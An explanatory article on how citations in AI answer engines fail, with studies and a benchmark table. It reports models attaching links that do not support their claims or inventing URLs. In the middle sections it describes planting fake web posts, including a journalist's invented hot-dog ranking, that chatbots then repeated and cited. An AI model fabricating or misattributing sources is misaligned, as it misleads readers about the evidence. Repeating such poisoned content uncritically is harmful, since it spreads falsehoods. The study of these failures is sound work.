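# How Citations Fail in AI Answer Engines: Unsupported Statistics, Off-Topic Pages and Unreachable Sources

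## What a citation in an AI answer is meant to do

An answer engine searches the web in response to a question and writes an answer with links to sources. The most widely seen is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the results of many Google searches. Google counts more than two billion users for them (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026). ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Claude work in much the same way when they search. Some researchers prefer "generative search engine"; *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), a study of three such products, uses the two names interchangeably.

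A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of pages for the user to read. An answer engine finds pages and writes an answer from them, with links beside its sentences so the user can open the pages.

A research agent is an answer engine that works through several rounds of searching, reading and reasoning before it writes a long report. Vendors call this "deep research". *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of both kinds of system, uses multi-step reasoning to distinguish research agents from ordinary answer engines, which summarise what they have retrieved. The distinction is not sharp. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation describes a single tool that can do a quick lookup or a research run of several minutes, depending on its settings.

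### A cited answer and its parts

Google gives developers an example in which a user asks who won Euro 2024, the men's European football championship. The Gemini model runs a search and replies that "Spain won Euro 2024, defeating England 2-1 in the final", with a link to an Al Jazeera page. It adds that this was Spain's fourth title, a record, with a link to a page from UEFA, European football's governing body. Each link has a data record containing the web address, the page title, and the start and end positions of the text that the link covers.

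A claim is one checkable statement in an answer. The sentence about the final makes at least three: that Spain won, that the opponent was England, and that the score was 2-1. A page could confirm the winner but not give the score, so researchers usually break answers into claims before checking them. Xu and colleagues did this for 7,583 AI Overviews collected in March and April 2026 and found an average of 12.9 claims and 8.1 cited pages per overview. Some sentences contain no claims, such as "That's a great question!", a pleasantry that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues mark as irrelevant to the query.

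A citation pairs a claim with a source, which the reader sees as a link or a numbered marker. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* defines it more simply, as a reference to a web address, which is enough for counting how often an engine links to a site but not for judging whether the link is any good. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) write a citation as a pair (*s*, *a*), where *s* is a statement and *a* a document. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents for a model to write from.) The statement and document have to be judged together, because the same document can support one statement and not another. A UEFA page, for example, may be an excellent source for the number of Spain's titles but not give the size of the crowd.

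A page that the engine only consulted is therefore not a citation. OpenAI lets developers retrieve the full list of URLs the model consulted, which it notes is often longer than the list of citations.

A passage is a piece of a page that the system gives the model to read, ranging from a search excerpt to a few paragraphs. Its size affects how easily anyone can check the answer. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* guide compares citing whole documents, blocks of text and ranges of lines. It recommends blocks for most systems because models handle them more easily than line ranges and readers find them more useful than a citation to a whole document.

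The excerpt a reader sees may be even shorter. In an example from Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, Claude answers that "Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan" and cites Shannon's Wikipedia article. The citation includes a quotation from the article, which the tool limits to 150 characters. The quotation includes the date of birth but breaks off partway through a list of Shannon's professions. It leaves out Petoskey, so a reader has to open the article to confirm the birthplace.

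### From question to cited answer

The products differ in their details, but the process comes down to six steps:

1. Search: the model judges whether the question needs the web and, if so, writes one or more queries for a search service to run.
2. Select: the system keeps some of the results and drops the rest.
3. Read: the model takes in passages from the chosen pages and, in some products, opens a page or looks for a phrase within it.
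4. Write: the model composes an answer from those passages and from what it learned in training.
5. Assign sources: the model, or separate software, attaches sources to the claims.
6. Display: the application turns these attachments into links or markers that the reader can click.

The system may search and read several times to answer a single question. According to Anthropic, a question about one fact takes one to three searches, and a comparison of several things takes ten or more. Citation assignment, the step that decides which source goes with which claim, can happen during writing, with the model producing a citation marker as it finishes a sentence, or afterward, with the system looking for a suitable page once the answer exists. It is therefore separate from finding good pages, and it can go wrong even when the search has gone well.

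### What the reader can expect of a link

OpenAI says citations are meant to build trust and help readers verify an answer. To verify a claim, the reader must be able to open the cited page, see that it is about the right subject, and find the claim there. In the football example, the Al Jazeera link has to lead to a live page about the 2024 final that gives the score as 2-1. If a link fails on any of these points, the reader cannot use it to check the sentence, even though it looks the same on screen as a link that works.

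Vendors write this expectation into their guidance. OpenAI's sample instructions tell the model to cite only retrieved sources that directly support the text, and never to invent a source identifier. The company also requires developers to show citations as prominent, clickable links. According to Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews are meant to let readers trace every claim to a specific retrieved source. To check whether a given answer meets these expectations, a reader has to compare it with the cited page.

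Most of a citation's persuasive effect comes before the reader compares the claim with the source. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of how chatbots might signal their reliability, describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people became more confident in an AI system's response when it came with sources. Those who verified the sources got better at telling when they could rely on the system, though some still relied on it too much. So a link raises confidence even if the reader never opens it, but it helps the reader judge the answer only if they do. A bad citation may therefore be worse than none, because it makes the sentence look checked.

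### The test of support

A page supports a claim if a reader who has only that page would agree that the claim is there. The standard formal version of this idea is "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues developed at Google Research and described in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). The test is whether the claim is accurate with "according to this source" in front of it.

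In the full definition, a statement *s* made at time *t* is attributable to *P*, the parts of a source that the system supplies with it, if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*", reading *s* as of time *t*. The time matters because whether some statements are true depends on when they are made. One of the paper's examples is that George Harrison, the Beatles guitarist, died over 15 years ago. A page that gives his date of death, 29 November 2001, supports that statement now but would not have supported it in 2010.

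The statement must also make sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" does not, because nobody can tell who "he" is or when he was that age. Rashkin and colleagues would first restore the context from the conversation: George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released. Their sample source, a paragraph from Wikipedia, gives Harrison's birth as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It does not give his age at the release, but the reader can easily work it out from the dates, so the paragraph supports the claim. A source can therefore support a claim without containing the same words or figure, as long as the reader can get from the page to the claim without outside help.

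The hard part of the test is deciding how much the reader may be left to fill in. In another of the paper's examples, a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions, which the source specifies only for the first film. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the citation passes.

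In their own studies, Rashkin and colleagues had people apply the test in two stages. Raters first read the system's output without the source and judged whether they could understand it. The researchers withheld the source at this stage because raters who can see it tend to use it to fill the gaps in a vague sentence. The raters then saw the source and judged whether it supported *all* the information in the output. An output failed if it contained one unsupported detail, used misleading wording or lost important context. Five raters judged each item, and the majority decided.

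Later work has kept the test but changed who applies it or how finely it is graded. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which concerns the training of research agents, uses an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a page supports a claim. The judge must use only the supplied sources and must preserve every name, number, date and qualifier in the claim. An equivalent paraphrase counts as support, but a shared topic or a merely plausible inference does not. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with five grades, which give more information about what went wrong. One grade covers a sentence whose claims are all in the source but which omits a critical qualifier. Rashkin and colleagues would have failed that sentence.

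### Support and truth

Nothing in the test asks whether the claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues say outright that they avoid judging factuality and leave the quality of the source to other measures. The instructions in *Dr.Credit* likewise tell the judge to ignore the authority of the source. A claim can therefore be true or false, and the page can support it or not, in any combination:

| | The cited page supports the claim | The cited page does not support the claim |
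|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. The page reports the same award. | Berlin is the capital of Germany. The page is about Berlin's night-life and does not mention the capital. |
| **The claim is false** | Thomas Germain is the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. The page ranks him first, in a contest that never took place. | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. The page describes a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. |

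The Oscar and Artemis examples come from the AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected. In the Berlin example, Wallat and colleagues imagine a model that learned the answer in training and cites a page because it contains the word "Berlin". The reader gets a correct answer but no evidence for it. This matters more with an unfamiliar statistic than with a capital city, because the link would not help the reader tell whether the model had correctly reproduced the figure from its training or made it up.

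A checker can tell that a claim is unsupported without knowing whether it is true. One AI Overview in Xu and colleagues' data stated that tickets for the 2026 Coachella music festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, so the claim is unsupported, though it might still be correct.

The word "hallucination" tends to hide the difference between whether a claim is true and whether its source supports it. Wallat and colleagues use the word for plausible output that is incorrect or fabricated, which mainly concerns truth, while Rashkin and colleagues use it for output that is not faithful to its source, which concerns support. "Unsupported" is the safer word for a claim that the cited page neither contains nor implies, because it leaves open whether the claim is true.

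A reader who opens the link can catch the Artemis error, since the correction is on the page. The same check would not expose the hot-dog claim, because Germain's article contains it. In February 2026 he published the article on his own website, ranking himself first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists based on a South Dakota championship he had invented. Within a day, as he recounts in the Namibian Sun's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Claude was not. By 25 February there was contrary information elsewhere online. A commenter under Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) had pasted a reply from the chatbot Grok that described the article as a deliberate fake.

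*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a similar but larger experiment. The researchers invented ten topics, including products, foods and places, and posted about each on YouTube and on the Chinese sites Sohu and CSDN. They then asked ten AI-search platforms three questions per topic every day for a week. Of the 2,100 answers, 680 (32.4%) cited one of the planted posts and 604 (28.8%) repeated a telltale detail from them. Because the topics were fictitious, few or no honest pages competed with the posts, and the rate for ordinary questions is probably much lower. But an answer that repeated a planted detail and cited the post it came from would pass the test of support. A reader would have needed a second source that did not depend on the post to discover that the detail was false.

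## The kinds of citation failure

Readers have to check whether a source is good evidence for a claim, as well as whether it supports the claim. Germain's hot-dog article supported the claim that the engines cited it for, but a journalist's own website is poor evidence for a title he gave himself.

### Six questions, asked in order

Six questions distinguish the ways a citation can fail. The table applies them to an invented example, in which an answer engine writes "In 2024, 34% of employed adults in Port Ellery cycled to work at least once a week" and puts six links after the sentence.

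| Question | Failure if the answer is no | Link in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the address ever exist? | Invented URL | An address in the style of the city's other reports, where no page has ever stood |
| 2. Does the page open for this reader? | Dead URL or gated page | A newspaper article about the city's travel survey, open only to subscribers |
| 3. Is the page about the matter? | Off-topic citation | A report on cycling in a different Port Ellery, in another country |
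| 4. Is it a suitable kind of source? | Unsuitable source | A bicycle shop's sales page that repeats the sentence without giving its origin |
| 5. Does the page contain the claim? | Unsupported claim (missing) | The city's cycling strategy, which describes new lanes but gives no share of commuters |
| 6. Does every number, date and qualifier match? | Unsupported claim (altered) | A summary of the 2024 survey: 34% cycled to work at least once a month, and 19% at least once a week |

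If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the source is unreachable. If the answer to either of the last two is no, the claim is unsupported, because the page doesn't contain it or contains a version that differs in some detail.

The order matters because each check usually depends on the one before it. A checker can't open a page that never existed, or judge what a page is about without seeing it. The subject comes before the details because details can match by accident. If the report on the other Port Ellery also gave 34%, it would agree with the sentence but still not be evidence for it. The checker also has to find the claim on the page before comparing "once a week" with "once a month".

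The order is less strict for suitability. Suitability depends on the subject and the claim, since the shop's page would be a natural source for the price of a bicycle. But a checker can still look for the claim on an unsuitable page, and in the example would find it there word for word. The question comes fourth because finding the claim on such a page does not settle whether the reader should rely on it. *Verified Misguidance* scores the two properties separately, and its cases include a fabricated claim attributed to an authoritative source and a faithful citation of an inappropriate one.

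After an early "no", the later answers may be "no" too, or they may be unknown. The report on the wrong city cannot support the sentence, whatever figures it gives. The newspaper article might support it, but only a subscriber could check.

Readers often struggle to tell an invented URL from a dead one, because both can produce the same error page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separates them using the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If a URL returns an error, the paper classes it as stale when the archive holds a copy from any date and as hallucinated when it holds none. The test is imperfect because the archive doesn't hold every page. The distinction matters mainly to developers, who can reduce dead URLs with a fresher search index but can only get rid of invented ones by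 stopping the model from making up addresses.

### Missing claims and altered details

The error in the last link of the example is the easiest to miss, because a reader who searches the page for "34%" will find it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, suggests how common this kind of error can be. Of 53 unsupported claims in the samples it examines, 47 used a value that existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. One "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, for example, was a time in seconds. The other six had no match in the files. The agents were reporting their own experiments, so the proportion may not hold for web pages, but it is a good reason to check what a number refers to even after finding it on the page.

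*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) classifies these failures much more finely, using nine categories that all concern a real source misrepresented by the citing sentence. Some categories cover changes to a fact, such as a wrong number, a wrong name or a reversed finding. Others cover changes in scope, as when a finding about Twitter becomes a finding about all social media. Separate categories cover a source that supports only part of the sentence and one that supports none of it.

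Such fine divisions are hard to apply consistently. When two of the researchers independently labelled the same altered citations, their agreement was 0.76 on one sample and 0.63 on another, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores are respectable, but they leave many borderline cases. Citation errors also predate AI. Liu and colleagues cite a review of the medical literature that found errors in about a quarter of citations by human authors.

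A cited page can also contradict the claim, as in the Artemis example. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a syndicated New York Times article from 2026, describes another case. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's AI Overview replied that there was no record of his induction, but it linked to the organisation's website, which listed him as an inductee.

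### Hallucination and link rot

Many bad citations involve no hallucination, in the sense of a false or invented statement. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, describes an answer about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines that reported about 91% efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19. The figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial, but the citation was off-topic because the identifier led to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The bicycle shop's page has the opposite fault, as Germain's article did. It supports the sentence it is cited for, but that sentence is false if the Port Ellery survey is right.

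An answer engine can become more accurate while its links support its correct answers less often. For the New York Times article, the AI company Oumi ran 4,326 searches on AI Overviews in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but among the correct answers, the share whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

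The standard was strict, since one unsupported claim was enough to fail an overview. Oumi also compared each overview only with the excerpts that Google's links pointed to, so some of the missing support may have been elsewhere on the page. Google objected that the questions came from a benchmark that contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Because both rounds used the same benchmark, this objection applies more to the figures for each round than to their movement in opposite directions between rounds.

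A single false answer can also have several kinds of citation problem, which checking the answer alone would not reveal. In another of the Miami Herald examples, an AI Overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. The first link led to a Facebook page that had photographs from a visit by Marley's daughter but no opening date. The second led to a travel blog that was inexact about the opening. The third led to a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987, so it both supported and contradicted the claim.

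"Hallucination" has other meanings besides the two described earlier. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, counts a response as hallucinated if it is incorrect or if its citations do not support it. Vendors of these tools have used the word more narrowly. According to the study, a Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use it only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. LexisNexis promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which was true only in the sense that the links led to real legal documents.

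Oumi calls any claim that the model's input does not support a hallucination. When the company writes that a third of the claims in AI Overviews are hallucinated, it means that the cited excerpts do not support them, and many of those claims may be true. *HalluLens* (2025) argues for separating hallucination from factuality. It defines hallucination as inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, whereas factuality depends on what is true of the world. By that definition, a model that faithfully repeats an error from its training data is wrong but has not hallucinated. A "hallucination rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

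Link rot, the gradual disappearance of pages from the web, explains only the dead URLs in the table. Most failing citations open normally. Jeong checked 4,863 citations from AI agents answering biomedical questions and found that only 0.7% failed to lead to a real paper. Of the rest, 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim, according to one LLM judge, and 10.6% according to another. Even on the lower estimate, a tool that only tests whether links work would have missed nearly all of these failures.

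Some failures belong in two categories. A URL that the model invented is both a hallucination and an unreachable source, because the reader cannot open it. The claim it is cited for may still be true, so it helps to say whether the model invented the claim or the source.

A fabricated reference can also have a working link. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, examined 100 fabricated references in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One listed a paper called "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" under a valid identifier, but the identifier belonged to a real paper with a different title and authors. Ansari calls this "identifier hijacking". It was the main fault in 4 of the 100 references and a secondary fault in 29. Such a link passes the first two of the six questions and fails the third, although the work that the reference describes does not exist.

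Ansari counted more than one fault in each of the 100 references. Recording only the first "no" gives each citation a single label, which makes counting easier but hides any other faults. For example, someone who replaces a dead link may then find that the page never contained the claim.

### Fourteen models, three tests

A large comparison from May 2026 gives an idea of which failures dominate. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 130 research questions to agents built on 14 models and had them search the web and write reports with links. A program then split each report into sentences, paired the sentences with their links and downloaded the linked pages. Each pair went through three tests:

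- Link works: the page returned readable content. Missing pages, timeouts, paywalls and blocks on automated readers all counted as failures.
- Relevant content: an LLM judge decided whether the page addressed the same topic as the sentence.
- Fact check: an LLM judge decided whether the page supported the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. A fact that the page contradicted or did not mention failed, and so did one the judge was unsure about.

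The first test covers questions 1 and 2, the second covers question 3, and the third combines questions 5 and 6. None of the tests covers suitability, so a sales page cited for medical advice could pass all three. The table rounds the scores to whole percentages and lists the commercial models first, from best to worst on the fact check, and then the three open-source ones. The last column gives the share of questions for which each model produced a report with valid citations.

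| Model | Link works | Relevant content | Fact check | Cited report produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 90% | 59% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% | 93% |
| Codex | 97% | 92% | 54% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 88% | 52% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% | 90% |
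| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 83% | 45% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% | 100% |
| Pixtral Large | 100% | 65% | 51% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 61% | 34% | 30% |
| OSS-120B | 84% | 69% | 24% | 40% |

Every model did worst on the fact check. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the simple averages are 98% for working links, 89% for relevance and 55% for facts. If every citation that failed an early test also failed the later ones, then about two of every hundred citations did not open, nine more opened on the wrong subject, and 34 more were on the right subject but did not support the sentence.

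A model's scores for working links and relevance are also a poor guide to its fact-check score. GPT-5.4 ranked second for relevance but tenth for facts. Checking that a link opens a page on the right subject rules out only the rarer failures. When the researchers let two of the models make more searches, the models' fact-check scores fell while their link and relevance scores stayed high.

The scores of the three open-source models at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret. None of these models produced cited reports for more than 40% of the questions, and their scores cover only those reports. Pixtral Large is the only model whose score fell more between the first and second tests than between the second and third.

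The method could have made the fact-check scores too low. If a link came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the preceding sentences that had no link of their own. Models often cite that way, but when the link was only for the last sentence, the earlier ones could fail unfairly. The relevance judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, so it could have rejected pages that reached the topic further down. Correcting that would raise the relevance scores and widen the gap.

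The boundary between the second and third tests is less clear than the table suggests. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, includes the sentence "The Taylor series is a finite sum of terms", with a link to an online calculus textbook. The citation should pass for relevance because the textbook covers Taylor series, but it should fail the fact check because the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum.

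Six LLM judges scored 624 such pairs on both tests, and a person reviewed the results. The judges disagreed on relevance in 263 cases and on facts in 115. Leung and colleagues found that disputes over relevance arose most often when a source was on the right topic but the facts were wrong. This suggests that some judges marked a page down for relevance because it did not support the claim. Some pages that a study reports as off-topic may therefore be on topic but fail to support the claim.

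### Other ways to divide the failures

The scheme most similar to the six questions comes from research on how academic papers cite one another. In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,444 citations one of six labels: unrelated, peripheral, misreported, contradicted, partially supported or accurate. A "peripheral" source is on a related topic but does not discuss the claim. When several labels fit, the citation gets the one listed first.

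Their scheme applies only when the cited paper is available, so it has no label for unreachable sources, and it does not assess whether a source is suitable. Unlike the six questions, it grades severity. The first four labels are major errors and partial support is a minor one. A wrong value would therefore be a major error and an over-generalised finding a minor one, although both would fail question 6.

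Other schemes classify failures by what happened inside the system. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares the output of each component of a research agent with the material that component received. A component may write something its input does not support, rely on input that had no citation, drop the citations, or pass on only some of them. To a reader, several of these failures can look like the same unsupported sentence. The distinctions are more useful to a developer deciding which component to repair.

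Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, distinguish a bad answer from a good answer with incomplete evidence. In their example, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. If the model answers "1960", no choice of citations can fix it, and they call this a response failure. If it gives the right date but cites only the second document, they call it a citation failure, because the reader still needs evidence that Kinshasa is the capital. The two documents support the answer only when read together, so a checker sometimes has to apply the fifth and sixth questions to several pages together rather than one at a time.

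"Citation failure" can also mean that an engine does not cite a page. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, which they wrote for website owners. They too work through stages in order, starting with whether the engine can read the page, and assign each page to the first stage it fails.

References that models write without any search need a different set of categories, because the model reconstructs the source from memory and most of the trouble comes at the first question. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, collected 17,443 such references from four models. Under no condition could they confirm that more than 47.5% of a model's references existed. They describe four recurring patterns:

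- A real journal or conference appears with a title it never published.
- Surnames from the right field form an author list that belongs to no actual paper.
- The DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, is invented or missing.
- The title is close to that of a real paper but does not match it.

Studies disagree about how many of these references are pure invention. Ansari classed 66 of the 100 NeurIPS references as total fabrications. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) classes only 6% of unverified references that way and 58.3% as probably real papers. Much of the difference comes from how the references were selected. People had already judged Ansari's references to be probable hallucinations. The 58.3% narrowly missed an automatic threshold for a match, and Ansari's sample would have excluded most references of this kind.

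The choice of definition can also change practical conclusions. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs that look for false references, using 14 types of error. Some types describe a real work with a wrong detail, such as the wrong conference. The program that ranks first depends on whether those errors count as hallucinations, and conferences have not agreed on whether they do.

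These schemes check whether a cited work exists and whether its details are right. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the real references supported the claims beside them, and Kim and colleagues also checked only the bibliographic record. An accurate reference to a real paper would pass even if the paper had nothing to do with the sentence citing it.

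## What the engine retrieves and reads

The text a model reads often differs from the page a user opens. Before answering, the engine writes queries, picks results, splits up pages and shortens the text, and each step can remove information that a claim depends on. The table shows what could be lost if someone asked how many adults in Port Ellery cycled to work each week in 2024.

| Step | What can go missing | Failure it can lead to |
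|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | Every outside source, if the model answers from its training | No links at all, or an invented URL |
| Rewriting the question into queries | The country or the year, if the query is just "Port Ellery cycling" | Off-topic citation |
| Fetching results from an index | The city's survey, if the index does not hold it | Unsuitable source, such as the bicycle shop |
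| Ranking and filtering | The survey again, if it ranks far below the shop | Unsuitable source |
| Cutting pages into passages | The heading or column label that goes with a figure | Unsupported claim (altered) |
| Fitting passages into the model's input | The end of a long page | Unsupported claim (missing) |

### Answering without a search

An answer engine does not always search the web. In OpenAI's main developer interface, the model chooses whether to search based on the prompt, while in an older one it always searches before answering. Anthropic tells developers that Claude searches for information that changes, such as prices and news, but directly answers questions about stable knowledge, such as established facts or basic science. In *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, the tester rhyannonjoy found that OpenAI's tool likewise skipped the web for unchanging facts and trivial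 maths in all three runs.

A study published by Cambridge University Press in 2026 measured how often models answer real users' questions without searching. It covers 13,929 answers to about 7,000 questions. LMArena, a service that lets users compare two models' answers to the same question, collected them in March and April 2025. The 11 models were four versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, five of Perplexity's Sonar, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Google have since replaced their models.

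In the models' logs, 15.6% of answers involved no page visits, and 30% gave no citations. The researchers counted a citation only if its URL was also in the search log, so an answer without a search could not have any. In about 14% of answers, therefore, the model visited pages but cited none of them. The GPT-4o models did not search in 24% of answers and gave no citations in 25%, so they nearly always cited something when they searched. The Gemini models did not search in 34% of answers but gave no citations in 92%.

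The Gemini figure may be too high because the researchers looked for links and numbered markers in the text of each answer, and Google's developer interface can return sources in a separate data record, as in the Euro 2024 example. Weak evidence suggests that Gemini still omitted citations in early 2026. In *Gemini citations decreased 23pp*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive reported a drop of 23 percentage points, but it monitored only 20 brands and warned that they might not represent Gemini as a whole.

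Skipping the search is often reasonable, since a short story, for example, doesn't need citations. In the study's category for games and creative writing, 40% of answers had none. Citations are at risk when a model adds URLs that it did not get from a search. About 7% of the URLs cited by the GPT-4o models were missing from the models' search logs. Either the logs were incomplete or the models had produced the URLs from memory of their training data, and a URL produced that way can be made up.

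The researchers also subtracted the number of pages each model cited from the number it had visited. For a typical current-affairs question, they estimated that Sonar and Gemini each left about three pages uncited, while GPT-4o left only 0.18. They suspected that GPT-4o's figure was low because OpenAI had trimmed the logs. One reason was that OpenAI's consumer product showed far more visits in limited testing.

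An uncited page may not matter to a reader who needs only one good source, but it is a problem if the claim came from that page and the link goes to another. The study did not test whether the citations were accurate, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### From the question to the results

When the engine does search, the model writes the queries. In Google's version, called "query fan-out", the model generates several related queries at once. For a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, Google's examples include a query about herbicides and another for "remove weeds without chemicals". Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, has described the same process on a company podcast. Search Engine Journal reports that the system retrieves results for each query and combines them into one answer.

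Each query retrieves pages that match it but may not suit the original question. A list of herbicides is a good result for the first lawn query but useless to a gardener who wants to avoid chemicals. If a query omits a condition, the search cannot account for it, and the model has to detect the mismatch when it reads the results. The wrong year or country is especially easy to miss, because the page can otherwise look like a perfect match.

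The queries then go to an index, a stored catalogue of web pages, and the engine can find only the pages in it. Google uses its own Search index. For OpenAI's models, the index depends on where a developer runs them. Microsoft's cloud supplies search results through Bing, while Amazon's supplies them from an index that Amazon built itself. The same GPT model can therefore have different pages to choose from on each cloud, so the results of testing its citations on one may not hold on another. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* points out that the same query can produce different sources at different times, even on a single platform.

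Ranking narrows the choice further. Lambert's *52% of AI Overview Citations Appear in the Top-10 Google Search Results* found that Google's AI Overviews cited the top search result 58% of the time. The figure was 38% for the first ten results together and 14% for the first 50, so a good source that ranks 60th has little chance of reaching the reader. The figures come from Originality.ai, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. They don't show that rank causes citation, since a page that answers the question well is likely both to rank high and to be cited.

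Some engines filter the results again before the model reads them. In recent versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude can write and run a short program that keeps only the relevant parts of the results. This saves space, but Claude has to decide what counts as relevant before it has read the text. A program that keeps only the lines that mention cycling, for example, could remove a footnote saying that the survey covered only the city centre.

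### Cited pages that are missing from the results

Some cited pages do not appear in the ordinary search results. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied these "non-retrieved" citations in Google's AI Overviews in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*. They used real search queries from MS MARCO Web Search on "Your Money or Your Life" topics, the search industry's name for subjects such as health and finance where bad information can do serious harm. AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents at a higher rate than human-written ones, even after the researchers controlled for search rank. The difference came mainly from non-retrieved citations and was largest at highly ranked positions.

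Outsiders can't observe which pages Google fetches. They can only compare the citations with the results that Google displays, so Google may have fetched a page labelled "non-retrieved". Lambert describes what appears to be the same data in *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated*. For each of 29,000 queries, Originality.ai collected the AI Overview, if there was one, and the first 100 ordinary results. It found that 52% of the citations led to pages outside those 100. Its detector classed 12.8% of these citations as AI-generated, compared with 7.7% of the citations to pages within the 100.

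There are several ordinary reasons why a cited page may not be among the results, and fan-out is probably the most important. The best page for "remove weeds without chemicals" may not be among the first 100 results for the user's original question about a weedy lawn, but Google could still have retrieved it with that query. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, its models also identify more supporting pages while they are generating the response. Some cited pages may appear elsewhere on the results screen, such as among the videos, rather than in the ordinary list.

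The share of cited pages missing from the search results also depends on how researchers count. Ahrefs, which sells tools for improving search rankings, ran a similar comparison in 2026 and found that 36% of cited pages were outside the first 100 when it counted only ordinary results, according to Search Engine Journal. That is well below Originality.ai's 52%. Ahrefs' *38% of AI Overview Citations Pull From The Top 10* suggests that fan-out explains why so many citations come from lower down or from outside the first 100. Ahrefs had found a higher share in the top ten in 2025, but it has since improved its citation detection, so some of the drop may not be real.

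A non-retrieved citation is therefore not evidence that the model invented the URL or failed to read the page. It also does not show whether the page supports the claim. Google's description of adding pages during generation leaves open the possibility that some citations are added after the fact, but comparing citations with the search results cannot detect them.

The finding about AI-generated text also needs care because it depends on software that can mistake human writing for AI writing, and Originality.ai could not classify 15.2% of the cited documents. An AI-written page may still be accurate. But people who check only the ordinary search results will miss many of the pages an AI Overview relies on.

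### Excerpts instead of whole pages

Most of these systems find and read pages in separate operations. Amazon's search operation returns titles, URLs and snippets, and a second operation fetches a page's content. With OpenAI's tool, only reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can open a page or search for a phrase within it. Google also offers developers a separate tool for reading pages, which Fortin (2025), in *URL context tool for Gemini API now generally available*, presents as a way to go "beyond search snippets" and give Gemini the full content of a page.

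A model can cite a page after reading only its search snippet. Suppose a search for cycling in Port Ellery returns the snippet "34% of adults cycled to work" from the summary of the 2024 survey. The snippet cuts off the next words on the page, "at least once a month". If the user asked about weekly cycling, the model may give 34% as the weekly figure. A reader who opens the link will see the missing words and wonder how the model overlooked them.

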